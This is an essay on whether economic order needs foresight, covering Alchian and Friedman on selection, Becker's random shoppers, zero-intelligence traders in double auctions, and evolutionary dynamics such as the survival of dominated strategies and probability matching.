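After showing what selection could do alone, Alchian put back some purpose and foresight, since he did not believe that real managers act at random. Managers want profits but can't work out how to get them, so they copy firms that seem to be doing well. This explains customs that otherwise look irrational, such as adding a conventional markup to costs or following a competitor's prices. Some managers copy badly and happen to find something better, which others then copy. Imitation, innovation and positive profits correspond to heredity, mutation and natural selection in biology.

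Managers also learn by trial and error, but Alchian doubted that this would lead them to the best policy. For that to happen, a manager has to be able to tell whether a trial succeeded, and each step towards the optimum has to improve on the last. He compared the manager to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock but might have to go down first to reach the top of the mound. If conditions are changing, the manager can't tell whether this year's policy is better than last year's, because any difference in profit may be due to the conditions.

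A manager who copies her rival's markup still has some foresight, since she expects copying to be profitable. But she may have no idea why the markup works or what any other markup would have earned. She has less foresight than the textbook requires, and less than even Simon's house seller has.

### Friedman's as-if argument

Milton Friedman used selection to defend the assumption that Alchian wanted to drop. In "The Methodology of Positive Economics" (1953), he argued that economists may assume that firms maximise expected returns, even though managers don't do the calculations. He compared firms to an expert billiard player, who makes his shots as if he knew the mathematics of colliding balls. Firms likewise behave as if they knew their costs and demand and had worked out the best policy. *The economic consequences of homo economicus* (Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer, 2013) describes him as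 holding that prediction is the only valid test of a theory, so a false assumption is acceptable if the predictions are good. Friedman added that selection gives us some reason to expect good predictions here. Even a firm that runs on habit or chance will prosper if its behaviour happens to match that of a rational maximiser, and lose resources if it does not.

Friedman and Alchian differ in how they treat the growth of leaves towards light. Friedman suggested that leaves grow on a tree as if each one deliberately sought the most sunlight, which helps us predict where they will be. Three years earlier, Alchian had explained how they get there without referring to a goal. He wrote that plants grow towards the sunny side of a building because the leaves that happen to get more light grow faster.

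The two approaches also make different predictions. Suppose the firms in an industry use methods that earn $10, $20 and $30 an hour, and that a method nobody has tried would earn $100. Alchian insisted that selection can only favour what somebody has tried, so his theory predicts that the $30 method will spread. On Friedman's assumption, the surviving firms should behave as if they had found the $100 method. Alchian wrote that economists need not even suppose that firms act "as if" they had the economist's diagrams. In a footnote he accepted that readers could use his paper to explain why the maximising model predicts well, but he warned them of the dangers.

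Peter Boettke, in a discussion published by Liberty Fund (2017), draws a similar distinction in the work of Fritz Machlup. He reads Machlup as saying that people use rules of thumb and that competition filters out the bad ones, although readers took Machlup to be making an as-if argument. Lagueux (1998) goes further in *Rationalité et sélection naturelle en économie*, concluding that economists cannot appeal to an anonymous mechanism and to intentional activity at the same time. This seems too strict if the two explain different steps. In Alchian's fuller model, managers copy each other on purpose, and competition then determines which of the copies last. But Lagueux is right that if selection alone explains why firms use a method, the managers' supposed calculations add nothing to the explanation.

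### What selection needs in order to work

Edith Penrose objected in "Biological Analogies in the Theory of the Firm" (1952) that Alchian took competition for granted. Animals compete because they have more offspring than the land can feed, but new firms appear because somebody hopes to make money. If nobody wanted profits, it is unclear why competition would be fierce enough to close inefficient firms. She also saw no good reason to assume that economists know what firms need to survive but the people running them don't.

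Her first point is good, but it restores a role for motivation more than for foresight. People who open restaurants need to want a profit, but they needn't know whether they will make one, and many wrongly expect to. Alchian partly answers her second point. To predict the effect of a wage rise, the economist doesn't need to know the best way to run a factory, only that the rise does more harm to firms that use a lot of labour. Managers can know this too, and some will act on it before the market forces them out.

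Sidney Winter's objection, in "Economic 'Natural Selection' and the Theory of the Firm" (1964), is more damaging to Friedman. Selection improves a population only if successful firms grow and keep doing what made them successful. Alchian's travellers meet the second condition because each sticks to one road. If they picked a new road at random every morning, those who had found petrol on Monday would be no more likely than anyone else to find it on Tuesday. Likewise, a firm that happens to set the right price this year gains no lasting advantage unless it has a habit or rule that will set the right price again. Even then, the market has tested the rule only at today's costs, and the rule may fail when costs change. Alchian relied on firms having "fixed internal conditions", so Winter's point clarifies when Alchian's argument applies. Friedman needs much more, because he wants selection to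 produce firms that respond to every change as a maximiser would.

### Shoppers who buy at random

Selection explains less about consumers than about firms, because consumers who choose badly aren't usually eliminated. Yet consumers buy less of a good when its price rises, which economists call the law of demand. The standard explanation is that they maximise utility, but Becker showed that the law could hold for a large group of consumers even if none of them maximised anything.

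He considered two extremes. Impulsive households choose as if by rolling a many-sided die, and inert households keep buying what they bought before for as long as they can.

Take an impulsive shopper with income m, who spends all of it on apples, at price p, and pears. The most apples she can afford is m/p. If she picks a point on her budget line at random, every quantity between zero and m/p is equally likely, so the average is halfway:

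mean demand for apples = m/(2p).

If the price of apples doubles, a consumer who chooses at random buys half as many on average. Peck's *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer* (2006) generalises this result. If she spends a random share α of her income m on apples at price p, she buys αm/p apples, which averages m/p times the mean of α. This average falls as p rises, whatever the distribution of α, as long as the mean is above zero. In Becker's case the mean is one half.

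A price rise also makes shoppers poorer, and they may buy fewer apples for that reason alone. To remove this effect, economists raise income just enough to keep the old average purchases affordable. Suppose apples and pears each cost $1, income is $100, and the price of apples then doubles.

| | Price of apples | Income | Mean apples | Mean pears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $1 | $100 | 50 | 50 |
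| After, same income | $2 | $100 | 25 | 50 |
| After, compensated | $2 | $150 | 37.5 | 75 |

The old average of 50 apples and 50 pears costs $150 at the new prices, so the compensated shoppers could still afford it, but their average demand for apples still falls to 37.5. The averages also satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference, because the new average basket would have cost $112.50 at the old prices, more than any shopper had. Peck points out that the averages exactly match the choices of a utility-maximising consumer who always splits her budget in fixed proportions. An economist who saw only the totals could therefore describe the market as one rational shopper, even though no one in it shops that way.

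Inert households lead to a similar result. Suppose they start out spread evenly along the first budget line. After the compensated price rise, those that were buying 50 apples or fewer can afford their old basket and keep it. Only those that were buying more have to change. A household that bought 80 apples and 20 pears, for example, would now need $180 and has $150. If these households keep their pears and cut back on apples, average demand across all households falls from 50 apples to about 44. Even if they keep as many apples as they can and give up pears, it falls to about 47.

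### How much the budget explains

Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, argues in *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) that the budget alone produces Becker's result, so it doesn't matter how consumers make decisions, or even whether "making decisions" is a useful description of what they do. If he is right, the law of demand requires neither foresight nor autonomy.

He overstates the case. A compensated price rise leaves the old average basket affordable, so the budget alone cannot make average demand fall. In the example, shoppers could buy up to 75 apples each. If they took the higher price as a sign of quality and spent four-fifths of their income on apples instead of half, they would buy 60 on average, up from 50. Peck's proof excludes this by assuming that the distribution of α stays the same when the price changes. Becker's result therefore covers many kinds of thoughtless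 behaviour, but not behaviour that shifts spending strongly enough towards goods that have become more expensive.

The random model gets other things wrong. The formula m/(2p) doesn't contain the price of pears, so a rise in that price would leave average apple sales unchanged. Real shoppers switch between substitutes, such as butter and margarine. The formula also implies that total spending on apples stays the same when their price changes, whereas people typically spend more on petrol when its price rises. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer use Becker's result against Friedman, arguing that non-rational behaviour is "equally predictive" and a less restrictive assumption, so economists should accept it by Friedman's criterion. Their claim of equal predictiveness holds for the law of demand but not for how one good's price affects sales of another.

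Their second conclusion is safer. Economists often argue that free exchange leads to an efficient outcome, in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. That argument depends on people choosing what is better for them. If shoppers buy at random, demand curves still slope down, but someone who hates pears will on average spend half her money on them. Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer say that we can then keep market order but not market optimality. Shalizi likewise argues that we can't use prices and quantities to measure people's welfare unless their purchases reflect what they want.

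*Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction* (Langlois, 2009) connects Becker's paper with a field study of 2,100 households in the Philippines, surveyed in 2003 and 2006. Getting a mobile phone led households to consume about 20 per cent less tobacco a month, apparently because they paid for calls with money that would have gone on cigarettes. Perhaps their limited budgets reduced their smoking where willpower had not, but households that weighed calls against cigarettes and preferred the calls would also have cut back. The finding doesn't show whether these households made that choice.

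### One random shopper

Becker said that his result held for markets, not for single households. An individual random shopper might buy 20 apples and 80 pears before the price of apples doubled, and 60 apples and 30 pears afterwards, so that she bought three times as many apples at twice the price. Each time, she could have afforded the other basket, which would have cost $90 of her $100 at the old prices and $120 of her $150 at the new ones. Choosing each basket over the other violates the weak axiom.

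If the shoppers pick independently each time, 37.5 per cent of them will buy more apples after the compensated price rise. With ten shoppers, total demand still rises about one time in seven. With a hundred, it rises about three times in ten thousand. The law of demand therefore holds more reliably as the number of shoppers grows, even though each shopper's choice remains unpredictable.

Becker concluded that evidence for downward-sloping market demand supports the claim that households act as if irrational just as well as the claim that they act as if rational. He thought he had strengthened the main theorems of economics, since they no longer depended on a disputed psychology. But he added that defending the theorems did not necessarily mean defending individual rationality.

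### Random choice as a benchmark

If random shoppers can mimic rational ones in the aggregate, researchers have to test whether individuals are consistent by studying their individual choices, with a test that random shoppers would fail. In "The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization" (1987), Stephen Bronars used Becker's random shopper to measure the power of such tests, defined as the probability that someone choosing at random would violate the axioms. A commenter on Langlois's post says Bronars also cited Becker's warning that we can learn little about individual consistency from aggregate data.

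In the example with apples and pears, a shopper violates the weak axiom only if she buys fewer than 50 apples before the change and more than 50 after it. A random shopper does the first with probability one half and the second with probability one third, so she fails one time in six. An experimenter who found that 83 per cent of subjects passed would therefore have no evidence that they chose differently from random shoppers. If he also allowed for small mistakes by counting anyone with an Afriat index of at least 0.9 as consistent, 93 per cent of random shoppers would pass.

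The test's power depends on how the budget lines cross. If income rises and prices stay the same, the new line lies outside the old one and no pair of choices can violate the axiom, so the test has no power. Experimenters can increase the power by offering many budgets whose lines cross near the middle.

*Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* (Moscati and Tubaro, 2011) surveys six experiments that used random behaviour as the alternative to utility maximisation. Moscati and Tubaro judge the as-if defence of rational choice theory "weak" in several senses, and argue that it has had a bad influence on the design of experiments. The defence is much weaker if the only evidence for it is a demand curve that consumers choosing at random would also produce.

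Choosing more consistently than chance is not evidence of foresight, however. A shopper who always spends half her money on apples and half on pears, because her mother did, passes every consistency test on any set of budgets. She needs to know the prices and be able to divide by two, but she needn't have compared any baskets or considered what she would enjoy. Comparing her choices with random ones can show that she is orderly, but not whether she is calculating or following a habit. To find that out, an experimenter would have to change something that matters only to a shopper who calculates, for example by telling her that this week's pears are sour.

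### Who sets the prices?

Israel Kirzner, in *Rational Action and Economic Theory* (1962), thought that Becker's model still relied on rationality. As Langlois explains the objection, Becker assumes that consumers take prices as given, so somebody on the supply side has to set them, presumably firms that notice changes in the market and respond rationally. Suppose that apples sell out by noon every day. The demand curve shows how many apples shoppers would buy at a higher price, but the price won't rise until a shopkeeper sees the empty shelf and realises that she could charge more.

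Peter Boettke and Frédéric Sautet summarise the dispute between Becker and Kirzner in their introduction to Kirzner's *The Economic Point of View* (1960), which they reissued with the whole exchange. Becker held that when people's opportunities change, they have to change what they do, even if they don't respond rationally to prices. Kirzner answered that Becker was implicitly assuming that people pursue objectives, which already makes them rational. Becker didn't concede in his February 1963 reply, which appeared alongside Kirzner's rejoinder. They never agreed, and Becker didn't mention the dispute when he reprinted his article in 1976.

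Becker's treatment of firms suggests how he could extend his argument to sellers. As Shalizi describes it, producers cannot run at a loss indefinitely. Higher prices make more ways of producing profitable, so more firms can stay in business, while lower prices force some firms out. One could add that sellers who set their prices at random will go broke if they charge less than their costs, and will sell nothing if they charge far too much. This might bring prices into a sensible range without anyone noticing an empty shelf. But this is a selection argument, so it has to meet Winter's requirements for such arguments. Sellers with good prices must keep them long enough to benefit, and conditions mustn't change faster than the bad sellers fail.

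Kirzner's argument is stronger for markets than for behaviour in general. An article on Econlib notes that economists who study decisions outside markets may find it irrelevant. They want to know what people do when a course of action requires more money, time or effort, and often nobody sets the amount. If a bridge closure adds an hour to the drive to the beach, fewer people will go, and we don't need a purposeful price-setter to explain the extra hour.

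Even within markets, Kirzner's objection doesn't require the full textbook agent. He belonged to the Austrian school of economics, which, as Boettke says in the Liberty Fund discussion, uses a very weak notion of rationality. On this view, a person who pursues a goal clumsily is still rational. The shopkeeper with the empty shelf has to want more money and think of raising her price, but she doesn't have to know how many customers she will lose. If she guesses wrong, she can change the price again tomorrow. Kirzner's argument therefore supports the claim that markets need purposeful people who are free to set prices much more than it supports the claim that those people need foresight. Whether markets need even such people is partly an empirical question, because one can build a market in which both sellers and buyers name prices at random, and see what happens.

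## Simulated markets with randomly bidding traders

In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) took an auction that economists had often run with people and replaced the people with "zero-intelligence" traders, programs that make random bids and offers. Unlike Becker's random shoppers, who faced prices set by others, these programs set the prices themselves. When they were prevented from trading at a loss, they captured nearly all the possible gains from trade. Gode and Sunder concluded that Adam Smith's invisible hand "may be more powerful than some may have thought".

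### The double auction

In a continuous double auction, buyers can make bids and sellers can make offers at any time. A new bid must be higher than the best bid so far, and a new offer must be lower than the best offer. When a bid equals or exceeds an offer, the two traders exchange one unit at whichever price came first. Many stock exchanges use some version of these rules.

The economist Vernon Smith tested the auction on people in experiments published in 1962. He privately told each buyer what a unit was worth to her and each seller what a unit would cost him. A buyer's profit was her value minus the price, and a seller's was the price minus his cost. Duffy, who surveys this research, describes a session with eleven buyers and eleven sellers. The competitive equilibrium, where the quantity demanded equals the quantity supplied, was six units at $2.00. In the first period the traders made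 only five trades, all below $2.00. Over the next four periods prices and quantities moved steadily closer to the equilibrium, although no trader knew anyone else's value or cost.

Economists judge such a market by its allocative efficiency, which is the total profit of all traders divided by the largest total they could have made. If a good is worth $10 to a buyer and costs a seller $2, their trade creates a gain of $8. The price only determines how they share it, so a market can be fully efficient even if its prices are erratic.

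### People against programs

Gode and Sunder used twelve programs, six buying and six selling, in five markets with different values and costs. Unconstrained programs picked any price from 1 to 200 with equal probability. Constrained programs also picked at random, but a buyer never bid more than its value and a seller never asked less than its cost. Neither kind remembered past prices or learned. The programs traded in 30-second periods, while graduate business students traded in parallel markets in four-minute periods.

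Duffy gives the average efficiencies and describes the prices.

| Traders | Average efficiency | Prices |
|---|---|---|
| Random, losses allowed | 78.3% | Swung widely, with no tendency towards equilibrium |
| Random, no losses | 98.7% | Scattered around equilibrium, less widely as each period went on |
| Business students | 97.6% | Settled near equilibrium |

The two kinds of program differed only in the no-loss rule, so that rule must account for the twenty-percentage-point gap between them. The students' extra intelligence added nothing to average efficiency, but it may have affected who got the profits. Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, notes that the students' individual profits drifted slightly towards their equilibrium levels over successive days, while the programs' profits did not.

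### Three buyers and three sellers

In *What Makes Markets Allocationally Efficient* (1997), Gode and Sunder later examined which market rules produce high efficiency. According to Ladley, they found that a market can lose gains in three ways: traders may make unprofitable trades, traders may fail to make profitable ones, or traders who should have stayed out may displace those who should have traded.

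In a small invented market, three buyers value a good at $10, $8 and $3, and three sellers have costs of $2, $4 and $11. The total gain is largest, at $12, when the $10 and $8 buyers buy from the $2 and $4 sellers and the other two traders don't trade. Any price from $4 to $8 is an equilibrium price.

In the first case, everyone names random prices between $0 and $12 and may trade at a loss. Given enough time, all six will trade. The buyers' values add up to $21 and the sellers' costs to $17, so the total gain is $4 however they pair off, and efficiency is 33 per cent. The efficiency of unconstrained traders therefore depends heavily on how bad the worst possible trades are, which the experimenter determines by choosing the values and costs.

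Now add the no-loss rule. The $11 seller can't trade, because no buyer will bid $11. The only thing that can still go wrong is that the $3 buyer gets the $2 seller's unit, which leaves one of the better buyers with nothing and reduces the total gain to $7 or $5. This is unlikely. If a buyer with value v and a seller with cost c each name one random price within their limits, the chance that they can trade is

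(v − c)² / (2v(12 − c)).

The chance of a trade is one in sixty for the $3 buyer and the $2 seller, and nearly one in three for the $10 buyer and the same seller. Pairs with a lot to gain therefore usually trade first, though neither trader is looking for a good deal.

The auction also helps, because a better buyer can outbid the $3 buyer before any seller accepts her bid. Suppose the six traders name prices in random order, start afresh after each trade, and continue until no profitable trade is left. They reach the best result 97 per cent of the time, and average efficiency is 98.7 per cent, which matches Gode and Sunder's average only by coincidence. If the traders instead met in random pairs until no profitable trade was left, average efficiency would be 98.0 per cent, so competition between bidders adds little here. Repeated attempts matter much more. If each buyer met just one seller,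 and each of them named just one price, average efficiency would be 16 per cent.

Prices in this market are much less orderly than its allocation. About 31 per cent of first trades are at prices outside the equilibrium range of $4 to $8.

### Erratic prices

Gode and Sunder claimed that prices, too, converged to equilibrium. Gjerstad and Shachat deny this in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* (2021). In their comparison, the median standard deviation of prices within a period was 8.53 for constrained random traders and 1.70 for human traders. They ask whether anyone would say the price of wheat had converged if the first buyer of the day paid $624 for a contract, the next $371 and the third $736, and the next day was similar.

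The random traders' prices become less scattered within a period without the traders discovering anything. Units with high values and low costs tend to sell early, so the remaining traders have narrower ranges to draw prices from. Duffy describes an experiment by Brewer and colleagues (2002) that removed this effect by giving traders new units to replace the ones they had just traded. The random traders' prices then showed no tendency to converge, while human traders' prices still converged.

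*Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that even the average price among random traders can differ from the equilibrium price. Suppose ten sellers each have one unit that costs them $4, and five buyers each want one unit and value it at $10. Competition among the sellers should bring the price down to $4. But a random seller is as likely to ask $9 as $5 and never asks less than $4, so the average price stays well above equilibrium. The average matches the equilibrium price when supply and demand are roughly symmetrical, as in Gode and Sunder's markets, because errors above and below it cancel out.

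Cliff and Bruten's improved programs, called zero-intelligence-plus traders, each adjust a target profit margin in response to the latest bids, offers and trades. Their prices came significantly closer to those of human traders. Gjerstad and Shachat favour a model in which each trader estimates from past trades how likely an offer is to succeed, then makes the offer with the highest expected profit. The median standard deviation of prices in this model was 1.74, almost the same as for people. These traders have foresight, since they attach probabilities to the results of their actions. Zero-intelligence-plus traders only adjust their margins after each event, so stable prices seem to require some learning but not necessarily foresight.

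Random traders sometimes predict human prices better than equilibrium theory does. In experiments, a price ceiling above the equilibrium price lowers the prices that people agree on, though in theory it should have no effect, because nobody needs to trade at the prices it forbids. Gode and Sunder found the same with random traders, whose average price falls when the highest offers are ruled out. Ladley adds that the ceiling has no effect on people if the experimenter introduces it after prices have settled. People apparently behave somewhat like random traders until they have learned what to expect.

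### What the no-loss rule assumes

Gode and Sunder called the no-loss rule a budget constraint and treated it as part of the market. Gjerstad and Shachat object that a budget depends on how much money a buyer has, not on how much she wants the good. A buyer with $50 can pay $12 for something worth $10 to her. To prevent this, the market's organisers would have to know what the good was worth to her and confiscate any money she had beyond that amount. They conclude that the rule describes the trader's behaviour. Economists call this individual rationality, meaning that an agent accepts only trades that leave it no worse off.

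This objection is correct. The contrast between 78.3 and 98.7 per cent shows how much efficiency improves when traders meet a weak standard of rationality, not how much the market achieves without rational traders, as was intended. People don't always meet even this standard. Duffy points out that subjects in some auction experiments bid more than they know the good is worth to them.

In *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, Tubaro likewise argues that the constrained traders are more rational than Gode and Sunder supposed. They don't maximise utility, but no trade they make reduces it. Each of them also obeys the law of demand on average. A buyer who values a good at $10 and bids at random up to that limit will match an offer of $2 with 80 per cent of her bids, but an offer of $8 with only 20 per cent. In Becker's model, by contrast, a shopper who hates pears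 may spend half her money on them. The no-loss rule links what traders pay to what they want, so high efficiency in Gode and Sunder's market means the goods went to those who valued them most.

The rule requires very little foresight, but it does require some. A trader who follows it must have a limit that reflects what the good is worth to it. It needs no information about what others will pay, how likely its bid is to succeed, or whether it could do better by waiting. Simon's house seller is in a similar position, since he knows his acceptable price and little else. For sellers, selection might provide even that little foresight, but it rarely eliminates buyers who overpay, so something else has to keep buyers' bids below what the good is worth to them.

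### Second chances

The no-loss rule describes the traders, but the auction's rules matter too. Hurwicz, Radner and Reiter (1975) proved that traders making random proposals will reach an efficient allocation if they never propose a trade that would harm themselves, assuming the rules let them keep making new proposals. Gjerstad and Shachat rely on this theorem when they call individual rationality both necessary and sufficient for an efficient allocation, which comes close to saying that the auction's rules hardly matter.

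In Gode and Sunder's auction, every trade cancelled all outstanding bids and offers, so the remaining traders had to draw new prices. Gode and Sunder described this rule as a simplification. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011), in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, tested how much it affected efficiency, with 200 constrained random traders and 500 runs of each version. Average efficiency was 91.0 per cent when traders redrew their prices after each trade, and 49.7 per cent when each trader's first price stood until the end of the session. The worst run with redrawing (75.9 per cent) was better than the best run without it (68.4 per cent).

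The no-loss rule was the same in both versions, so it can't be sufficient on its own. A buyer who values a good at $10 and happens to bid $1 will probably buy nothing if she is stuck with that bid, but it does no harm if she soon gets to bid again. LiCalzi and colleagues also found that some partial schemes worked about as well as cancelling every bid after every trade.

*Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* reports that learning makes the market much more efficient when traders cannot redraw their prices, but slightly less efficient when they can. Learning and redrawing therefore seem to be partial substitutes, since a trader who can redraw many times can find a workable price by chance.

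### Structural rationality

In *Study of Organization without Strategy*, Mousavi and Sunder (2023) propose the term "structural rationality" for what such markets achieve. It means that a good overall outcome emerges when many agents interact within a set of rules, even if no agent has a strategy. They add it to the two kinds of rationality Simon had distinguished, substantive rationality, which concerns what people choose, and procedural rationality, which concerns how they choose. They do not claim that individual behaviour is irrelevant, or that most outcomes in organisations arise this way.

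Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2005) tested a model with random traders against data on eleven stocks from the London Stock Exchange. The model explained 96 per cent of the variation between stocks in the bid-ask spread, the gap between the best bid and the best offer, and 76 per cent of the variation in how quickly prices wandered. But both measures describe how a market operates, and a stock can have the predicted spread even if it doesn't go to the investors who value it most.

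Structural rationality applies the standard of success to a whole market. The market has no goal of its own, so an economist has to choose the measure of success, and the verdict depends on that choice. The constrained random traders do about as well as people when the measure is total gains, but much worse when it is the steadiness of prices.

The answer also depends on the kind of market. In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder (2023) accepts that some market outcomes are robust to differences in traders' intelligence while others are sensitive to them. Duffy's survey has several examples of sensitive outcomes. In one, entering the market costs sellers a lot, so those who enter at the wrong time can lose heavily. People find this market difficult, but random traders do significantly worse. In another, agents trade two goods and accept only exchanges that benefit them. Random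 agents reach a point where nobody can gain without someone else losing, but usually not the competitive equilibrium. Some end up with less than they could have obtained at the going price, in effect subsidising the others. Crockett, Spear and Sunder proved that the agents will reach equilibrium if those who gave a subsidy in one period insist on better terms in the next, which requires memory and some calculation.

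### The traders and the rule-makers

Random trading can make a market efficient even when individual traders could earn more by trading differently. Suppose the $2 seller in the example above sells for $2.50 when a short wait would probably have brought her $6. She has done badly, but the total gain is the same because the buyer gets the extra $3.50. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman started with markets in which no trader could gain by switching to another of a few simple random, or zero-intelligence, strategies. They found that a program that learned from experience could discover more profitable strategies.

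The programs probably lack autonomy too. Each draws a number and submits it, and we can explain everything it does without supposing that it compared prices. List would presumably say that such a program makes no choices. If so, the market reached an efficient allocation without traders who choose freely, though this leaves open whether any individual could behave rationally without choosing.

The simulated traders bid at random, but people freely chose the rules of the market. Duffy remarks that market institutions are human creations that people continually revise. Somebody decided that the highest bid should have priority, that a trade should be binding, and that traders could try again. Gode and Sunder wrote the no-loss rule into the programs and gave each one its value or cost. The simulated market's good results, like the vending machine's correct change, may be due partly to the foresight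 of the people who built it. Real auction rules might instead have spread by selection, if traders left badly run exchanges for better ones without knowing why the better ones worked. We can't learn from the simulation whether that happened, because its rules were fixed before the first bid.

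## Mathematical results on selection and learning

Unlike Gode and Sunder's auction, natural selection does not need anyone to write its rules, and neither does learning in which an animal repeats actions that have worked before. Alchian argued informally that good behaviour can arise without anyone foreseeing it. Mathematicians and economists have proved theorems about selection and learning that give conditions for this.

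### Selection against bad strategies

Suppose that the members of a large population play a game over and over, each always using the same strategy. Write xᵢ for the share of the population using strategy i, Fᵢ for what that strategy currently earns, and F̄ for average earnings. In the replicator equation, which Taylor and Jonker introduced in 1978,

rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ × (Fᵢ − F̄).

In the replicator equation, a strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. The equation fits a species in which offspring inherit their parents' strategies, as well as people who occasionally observe someone at random and are more likely to copy him the better he is doing.

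One strategy strictly dominates another if it earns more whatever everyone else does. Game theorists ask little of a rational player if they ask only that she avoid dominated strategies. The replicator equation implies that

rate of change of (xᵢ/xⱼ) = (xᵢ/xⱼ) × (Fᵢ − Fⱼ).

If strategy i always earns at least one unit more than strategy j, the ratio of i's population share to j's rises at least 22,000-fold in ten units of time, and j dies out. Akin proved this in 1980. Samuelson and Zhang (1992), in *Evolutionary stability in asymmetric games*, extended the result to all imitation processes in which strategies that earn more have higher percentage growth rates. Neither result requires anyone in the population to know that j is dominated.

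Selection can make a population worse off by eliminating dominated strategies. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the cooperator earns nothing. Defecting dominates cooperating, so selection eliminates the cooperators. If almost everyone cooperates at first, the population's average earnings fall from nearly 3 to 1.

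### How dominated strategies survive

Pure imitation cannot introduce a strategy that nobody is using. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2010) proved in *Survival of Dominated Strategies under Evolutionary Dynamics* that dominated strategies can survive when members of a population sometimes try something new, although one might expect this experimentation to help the population.

Hofbauer and Sandholm start from a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win scores 1 and a loss scores −2. When Paper is common, people switch to Scissors, then to Rock, then back to Paper, so play never settles down. They add a fourth strategy, Twin, which is the same as Scissors except that its score is always lower by a small amount d. Scissors therefore strictly dominates Twin.

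Suppose that people switch to any strategy that earns more than their own, at a rate proportional to the gain, and that d is 0.3. In a population of Paper players, who earn nothing, Scissors earns 1 and Twin earns 0.7, so seven people switch to Twin for every ten who switch to Scissors. Some Twin players later move to Scissors, but Rock becomes popular before they have all done so, and more people switch to Twin the next time Paper is common. In numerical analysis, Twin kept returning to at least 10 per cent of the population when d was as high as 0.31, and to at least 1 per cent when d was 0.66.

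The general theorem covers every process that meets four conditions. The process responds smoothly to changes in earnings, strategies that earn more tend to spread, change doesn't stop while anyone could still gain by switching, and people sometimes discover an unused strategy when it is the best one available. For each such process there is a game in which a dominated strategy survives from most starting points. A small departure from pure imitation can be enough for this to happen. In one example, the dominated strategy, Twin, survived under a mix of nine parts replicator equation to one part direct comparison.

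Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, explain that processes with innovation favour rare strategies, because someone who compares all the options considers Twin however few people play it, whereas a copier seldom meets anyone who does. The paper also shows that dominated strategies can survive under imitation if people copy in a way that favours rare or common strategies.

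Dominated strategies can survive only where play keeps changing. If the population settles, nobody can gain by switching, so nobody is using a dominated strategy. Hofbauer and Sandholm accept that a player who knew Twin was dominated would avoid it, but doubt that people can always recognise this in large, complicated games. In such games, knowing the consequences of every option would help players avoid dominated strategies in a way that chasing current earnings does not.

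### Whose success?

In the prisoner's dilemma, what is best for each player is bad for the population. What is best for an individual can also differ from what is best for the population when nobody's choice affects anyone else. Brennan and Lo (2012), in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*, imagine animals that can nest in a valley or on a plateau. Three generations in four are sunny. In a sunny generation, a nest in the valley yields three offspring and a nest on the plateau yields none. In a rainy generation, the valley floods and the results are reversed. The animals cannot forecast the weather. Each inherits a probability f of nesting in the valley, nests once, and passes f on to its offspring.

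One animal's expected number of offspring is 3 × (0.75f + 0.25(1 − f)). This is highest, at 2.25, if it always picks the valley. But the same weather hits every nest, so the first rain wipes out a lineage that always picks the valley. A large lineage with some other f multiplies by 3f in a sunny generation and by 3(1 − f) in a rainy one. Over many generations its growth per generation approaches

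(3f)^0.75 × (3(1 − f))^0.25,

which is highest when f is 0.75. The lineage grows fastest if its members match the odds of the weather.

| Chance of picking the valley | One animal's expected offspring | Long-run growth per generation | Simulated population, generation 13 | Simulated population, generation 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.05 | × 0.85 | 87 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1.50 | × 1.50 | 462 | 61,131 |
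| 0.75 | 1.88 | × 1.71 | 31,149 | 173,996,290 |
| 0.90 | 2.10 | × 1.56 | 435 | 7,203,495 |
| 1.00 | 2.25 | 0 (extinct) | 15,943,230 | 0 |

The populations come from Brennan and Lo's simulation, which started with ten animals of each type. Each type appears to have had its own weather, so the last two columns partly reflect luck. The animals that always picked the valley had thirteen sunny generations in a row and died out in the fourteenth. The chance of thirteen sunny generations in a row is about 2 per cent.

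If the weather varied independently from nest to nest, about three quarters of the valley nests would succeed in every generation. A large lineage would then grow at the rate in the second column, and the animals that always picked the valley would take over instead. The odds and the number of offspring are the same in both cases, but selection favours different behaviour because in the first case all the nests have the same weather.

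An animal that nests on the plateau can expect only a third of the offspring it would have had in the valley, but a lineage whose members never nested there would be extinct. Brennan and Lo call the behaviour a primitive version of altruism. Whether it is rational depends on whether it is judged by the animal's own success or by the lineage's.

Which choice is most successful also depends on how success is measured. The lineage that always picks the valley has the largest expected population at every date, even though it almost certainly dies out. Its chance of surviving 25 generations is less than one in a thousand, but if it survives, its population is so large that it dominates the average. Someone who cared only about the expected number of descendants would therefore still pick the valley every time.

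Matching the odds is not always best for the lineage. Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021) explain in *To maximize or randomize?* that randomising helps a lineage grow faster only if each option sometimes does much better than the other. If the right site yielded two offspring and the wrong one still yielded one, a lineage that always picked the valley would grow by a factor of 1.68 per generation, against 1.61 for one that matched the odds.

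Brennan and Lo also consider intelligent animals, which they define as those whose choices correlate with what will turn out best. An animal that could sense the coming weather would have three offspring every time. Its lineage would outgrow those of the best randomisers as long as the equipment for sensing the weather reduced its offspring by less than 43 per cent. Selection can therefore produce foresight without involving any, but if the reduction is larger, the animals that nest at random leave more descendants.

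### Do markets favour true beliefs?

A gambler who must bet all her money every day on sun or rain, and wants it to grow as fast as possible, should also split it in proportion to their true probabilities. This is called the Kelly rule. It suggests how a market might come to behave as if its traders had correct beliefs, since traders who bet on false beliefs would gradually lose their money to those who bet on true ones.

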